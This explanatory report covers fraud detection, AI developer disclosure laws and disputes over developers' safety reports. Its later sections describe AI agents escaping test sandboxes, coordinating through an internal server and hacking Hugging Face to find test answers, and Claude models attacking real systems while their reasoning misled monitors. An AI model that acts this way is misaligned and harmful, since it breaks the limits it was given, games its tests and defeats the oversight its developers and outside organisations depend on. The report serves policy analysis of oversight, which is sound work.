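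The figures of two and 128 count different things, so their ratio, 1.6%, is not the share of misconduct that the authorities discover. Many of the internal cases may be too minor for any regulator to pursue, and there is no indication that the companies had lied to a regulator about them. The files also leave out any misconduct the companies failed to notice.

### Putting the estimates on the same scale

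Some of these estimates are yearly and others cover the whole life of a fraud, so comparing them directly is misleading. The last column below converts the yearly figures to five years, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Source | What the authorities or others had to discover | Published estimate | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | American price-fixing cartels | At most 13–17% a year | At most 50–61% |
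| Ormosi | Firms in European cartels | Mostly below 20% a year | Mostly below 67% |
| Zakolyukina | Intentional misstatements of profit | 2.95% a year | 13.9% |
| Dyck and colleagues | Serious misreporting to investors | About 33% | Not a yearly rate |
| Curtis and colleagues | Backdated stock options | 11.5–16.1% corrected | Not a yearly rate |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Punishable misrepresentation | 3.5% penalised | Not a yearly rate |

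Much of the disagreement about how often false accounts are discovered probably comes from differences in how serious a falsehood must be to count. Zakolyukina's model includes small exaggerations that hardly move the share price, which few people would look for. The frauds that lead to lawsuits are larger and harder to hide. A single detection rate for all misreporting would therefore mean very little.

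The data are also old. The cartel figures begin in the 1960s, and none of the accounting estimates here relies on data from recent years. Detection may have changed since then, and in August 2026 the SEC announced a new unit for accounting cases, according to a post on Columbia Law School's business law blog.

### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it, and this was often not the person who became famous for it. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

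In about 30% of cases the company's own management or board brought the problem to light, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
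| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The SEC, whose job is to police securities fraud, exposed about half as many cases as the regulators of particular industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to the effort needed to find evidence. Industry regulators and employees come across it in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to search for it. Journalists expose a larger share of the biggest scandals, so their share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the size of the penalty.

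These are shares of discovered fraud, so they can't show who would be best at finding the rest.

Employees have the best information, but those who speak up usually suffer for it. Among those whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors also have little to gain from exposing a fraud. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way.

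Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act, under which Dinesh Thakur received his share of the Ranbaxy settlement, gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its firms had. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

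The evidence for rewards is only suggestive, because just 27 cases in the sample involve employees and healthcare could differ in other ways. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that legal protection alone led employees to expose more fraud, but their data end only two years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave corporate whistleblowers new safeguards against retaliation. Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron-era reforms, which included a new standard giving them more responsibility for finding fraud.

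## What must AI developers disclose, and what if it is false?

The detection estimates above come from industries that have had reporting rules for decades, whereas AI developers' disclosure duties are much newer. The European Union's began in August 2025, California's in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will begin in January 2027. The maximum fine for a misleading disclosure ranges from $1 million in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. No federal law in the United States specifically requires developers to disclose how dangerous their models are.

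### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have many more duties.

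Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

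A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models that its own staff use. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

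Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

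Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

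- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

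A developer that learns more after filing a report "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. The nuclear regulator's enforcement policy, by contrast, gives companies a strong reason to correct their errors quickly.

### When a statement breaks the law

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. These bans also apply outside official filings, so a misleading blog post could break the law.

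SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. If its managers sincerely believe this but nobody has tested it, the statement was made in good faith, but a court could well find it unreasonable. SB 53 is therefore stricter than section 1001, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly lie to the government, and more lenient than the nuclear rule, which a company can break by making a mistake even if it was careful.

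The state would find it harder to punish a company for never mentioning a danger than for making a misleading statement about it. It would have to show that the company had left the danger out of a document it was required to publish or submit.

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. It covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

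Legislators weakened the bill considerably to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and added the good-faith exception. They also restricted some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, and made the internal risk assessments confidential.

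### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The main difference for incident reports is a shorter deadline, as developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

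Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

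Congress could override all three laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the Office of Emergency Services designates one that is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53.

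Federal officials may also be reviewing models without a published law. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group suing for government records alleges that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" governs frontier models. Section 1001 applies to any answers developers give to federal officials' questions.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began on 2 August 2025. For models already on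 the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers that sign this chapter give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a model report for each release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples let an official see what the test involved, but they can't show that a score is correct. California requires only a summary of results.

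The Code also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms, such as damage to someone's health. A developer may therefore have to report a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

The Commission can also ask a developer for documents and information, and set a deadline for the answer. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently provides "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The rule resembles the one the Commission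 used against Facebook over WhatsApp, but the maximum percentage is three times as high.

The table lists the main duties. In the EU rows, the fines are for breaching the Act, and the model report and the deadlines in days come from the Code.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
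| California: transparency report | Public | By the model's release | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
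| California: no materially false or misleading statements | Anyone | At all times | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York: safety incident (from 2027) | State | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois: independent audit (from 2028) | Independent auditor | Yearly | Civil penalty, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| EU: model report | AI Office | By the model's release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
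| EU: answer to an information request | European Commission | Date set in the request | Same |
| EU: serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Same |

### Consumer and securities law

A developer's safety claims are also subject to general consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about something likely to affect their decisions, such as how safe a chatbot is for children. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but once it has obtained an order against the company, it can seek more than $50,000 for each breach. California's consumer laws allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation even for a first deceptive claim, and a court can treat a claim made to many customers as many violations.

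Securities law matters more for developers whose shares trade on a stock exchange, including Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bars companies from misstating a material fact to investors or omitting one that investors need to avoid being misled by what the company did say. The SEC or the investor suing must show that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue under this rule over pure silence, so a company is less exposed to such suits if it never discusses a test result than if it describes only part of it.

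The standard is much stricter for the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who bought shares covered by those documents can sue over a material error or omission without proving the company knew of it. Damages can in theory equal the full price investors paid for those shares. A newly listed developer could therefore pay far more for a misleading description of its safety practices in its share prospectus than for the same description in a report under SB 53.

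These laws are still a poor substitute for a duty to inform a safety regulator. A dangerous test result may not be material to investors if the company fixed the problem cheaply. Investors also tend to sue after the share price has fallen, when it is too late for a safety regulator to act early.

### What developers can leave out

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack.

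The definitions show how this could happen. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, either physical injury or damage connected to a catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and copies its files will usually cause neither. The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident meets these definitions.

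SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its section on whistleblowers, where a theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of such a theft can therefore qualify for protection, although the company wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

An even larger gap concerns dangers that a developer discovers before anything goes wrong. Suppose an unreleased model tries to copy itself to an outside server during a routine test, and a safeguard stops it. The developer does not have to report this within 15 days unless the attempt meets the narrow test for deception. The finding may appear in a confidential summary if the developer assesses the risks of internal use, and in a transparency report if it releases the model. If the developer abandons the model, the public may never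 find out about the attempt.

American law has no general rule for AI like section 8(e), the rule on chemical risks in the DuPont case. The EU comes closer, but the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the duty to report serious incidents covers a model that has never been released. The Code does, however, ask developers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

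SB 53 also lets developers write the standards they have to meet. If a developer promises in its framework to retest its models every three months, it breaks the law when it misses a test. A competitor that promises to retest "when appropriate" can skip the same test with little legal risk. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Illinois's audits won't solve this, because the auditor will check whether a company has followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good.

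*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, offers a reasonable argument for starting this way. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for officials to know which rules would work. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and is then meant to check their claims, but SB 53 has no routine procedure for doing so. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but the law doesn't specifically entitle it to the test records behind them. The Attorney General could seek those records in an investigation or lawsuit.

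Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies set formal safety standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group also points out that SB 53 is hard to update, because California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions every year but the legislature has to pass them.

### OpenAI's request and California's next steps

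On 21 August 2026, about a month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

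The proposal would cover behaviour like the Hugging Face hack, but its wording is narrow. A model that shut down another company's servers without exposing confidential information might not be covered, and neither might one that escaped into OpenAI's own network. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer's monitoring could detect another such hack and the developer would still have no duty to tell the state.

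OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In an August 2025 letter, it warned Governor Gavin Newsom against a patchwork of state rules and asked him to harmonise California's with national standards (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the new requirements could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI says it has already tightened its own security at considerable cost, so the requirements would make rivals pay for measures it has partly paid for. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary.

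The moat argument would be strong if the new duties applied to every developer, but it is much weaker if California restricts them to companies with over $500 million in revenue, as it does with most of SB 53. OpenAI's motives also matter less than whether the amendment would work, since a self-serving amendment could still be an improvement.

State officials have since proposed much broader changes. In September Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, and on 18 November his office published their recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. These measures would address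 all three gaps, although the benefit would depend on how legislators defined an incident.

Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the Governor of California describes them, neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an assessor or auditor. That would take further legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

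## How complete and accurate have AI developers' disclosures been?

Nobody has yet checked AI developers' reports against an independent record, as researchers checked nursing homes' reports against hospital bills. The best measurement so far is narrower and shows that developers clearly announce only about a third of the important changes they make to their safety frameworks. Most of the other evidence consists of allegations by a watchdog group and California's Attorney General that OpenAI broke its safety promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have also admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems without the companies noticing at the time, so even an honest developer can publish a false report.

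### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so the developer can lighten its obligations by rewriting the framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this rewriting developers disclose to readers. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu compared their 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

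The comparison covered 710 commitments, such as a promise to test a model before release. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will test every model" with "we may test some models" would be material.

Zhu then looked for each material change in the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the changes into three groups:

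- An announced change is one that a reader of the account would learn about, including whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker.
- A partially announced change is one where the account names the commitment or its general topic but doesn't explain what changed or in which direction.
- A silent change is one where the account doesn't mention even the topic.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

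strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. In its changelog, it explains four, covers three with only the words "we updated our testing provisions", and leaves out three. The strict rate is 60%, because it counts both the vaguely described changes and the omitted ones. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, so it is 30%.

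The real figures are close to that. Developers published an account of eight of the 12 revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of those changes, 64% were silent under the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% under the lenient standard (26% to 35%).

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
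| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left their 88 material changes out of the rates. Counting those changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to about 71%.

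Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research and development, which it illustrated with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside testing, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

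Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since changelog writers may just be more eager to describe new safeguards. Omitting a change from the changelog isn't a false statement, because the new text is public and a determined reader can usually compare it with the old one. But the omission can mislead an official who relies on the developer's summary. An auditor who sees only the current version will hold the developer to the weaker promise without knowing a stronger one existed.

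Developers have sometimes made it needlessly hard to compare versions of their documents. They replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

### How reliable the 64% is

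AI models did most of the sorting. A Claude model sorted the changes first, and Zhu decided the doubtful cases. Zhu had written the rules and expected to find silent changes, and no other person sorted the changes independently. Two other Claude models then sorted a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a change was wholly silent, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate announced changes from partially announced ones.

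The strict rate depends on that second distinction. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% under the two models' decisions and 58% under Zhu's. The lenient rate's weakness is that it fell a long way during the checks, when Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. So the finding that developers leave a large share of changes unexplained is better supported than either percentage. The coders were Claude models, and some of the documents they coded came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, though Anthropic's rates of 56% and 67% show no obvious favouritism.

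The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a developer loosens five related commitments and describes the changes in one vague sentence, they count as five silent or partially announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

California's SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them to record in a changelog how and why the framework changed. A general summary can satisfy both requirements. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but there is no sign of improvement.

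Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline, which is a copy of the new document with every edit marked, would automatically satisfy this duty. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions. The one redline Zhu examined in full marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries did not mention. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes.

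A redline marks trivial edits as prominently as important ones, so a list is better for a busy official. The proposal would take developers little work, since they know what they changed. The EU's AI Office wouldn't need a new law to measure unannounced revisions, because the Code already requires developers to send it every update within five business days.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own frameworks. OpenAI denies it.

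The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. For models at that level, OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards to keep the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

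OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. It acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

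Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company published it only alongside the first model for which it was needed. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests used to decide whether it applied. An outsider who read the framework in January couldn't have been sure what OpenAI had promised.

The second accusation, made in September, is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company says it will assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give each danger a risk tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) did not include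 any tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published evaluations of the models under the Preparedness Framework, including an unflattering one that put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity risk. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's models had demonstrated that danger in July.

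In this reply, OpenAI explains why it published other ratings, but not where the promised tiers are. It may have assigned them without publishing them. If so, the dispute is about whether its framework, or the legal duty to summarise risk assessments, required it to publish them. The Attorney General's office has not announced a finding on either accusation, and in February it declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

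### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Attorney General did act over the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to be confined to sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its agents (running copies of the models) got online by exploiting an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

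California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, but failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. One of those policies was the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

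According to the complaint, OpenAI also acknowledged to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them.

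These figures don't give a rate of misleading disclosures, because some of the 80 may have been trivial and OpenAI may have discovered others only when it searched old records after July. California law may not have required it to publish any of them, since SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow class of incidents. OpenAI itself supplied the higher figure, so on this point it told the regulator more than it told the public.

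The Attorney General nevertheless accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. His office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and he says that the company "failed to substantially comply". By his account, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Openly refusing to answer isn't deception, because the regulator knows that something is missing. But like an omission, it leaves the state unable to tell how serious the incidents were.

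The two sides also seem to differ about who discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, which may have helped OpenAI make the connection, but the two versions are still hard to reconcile.

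The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance provision, which the state is using to argue that unsafe testing endangers the public. It does not cite SB 53. That omission makes sense for the state, because California had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an unlawful practice.

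The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each customer who read a misleading claim. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order changes to how the company tests its models, which could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

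OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

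### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic in late September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make senior AI executives testify. The request for marketing material suggests the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their records show.

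The European Commission's AI Office has also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had decided that the documents they volunteered weren't enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though it said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). It has also asked whether the hacks affected any EU-based organisations.

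Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. The exemption may matter less for the companies' replies, because the Commission can fine a company for negligently misleading answers.

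Neither regulator has announced a finding of wrongdoing.

### What the developers did not know

A company can report everything it knows and still be wrong. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems, but there had been at least four.

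In a later assessment, Anthropic said that the AI agents it had used to search for the relevant transcripts had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was about to investigate the incidents independently. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

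Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also wrong. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. The company had inferred this from Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly called the internet simulated. Its researchers later reran parts of the tests with stronger clues that the targets were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote.

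An AI developer relies partly on its product's own explanations, which can be misleading. The pump maker from the opening example doesn't have this problem, because a pump doesn't explain why it leaked. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitoring tools on the old transcripts and found that these tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other tools, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

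Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs, but not the people who needed to know about them. Agents left the first message on the internal server on 12 May and gained internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, OpenAI opened a security investigation, but its leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. They had the server rebuilt and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

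OpenAI recognised the problem only on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. If a regulator had asked the security leaders on 6 July whether any models had organised themselves across separate tests, they could sincerely have answered no. Boeing's technical pilots likewise didn't know at first that engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds, so they gave the FAA's training officials outdated information.

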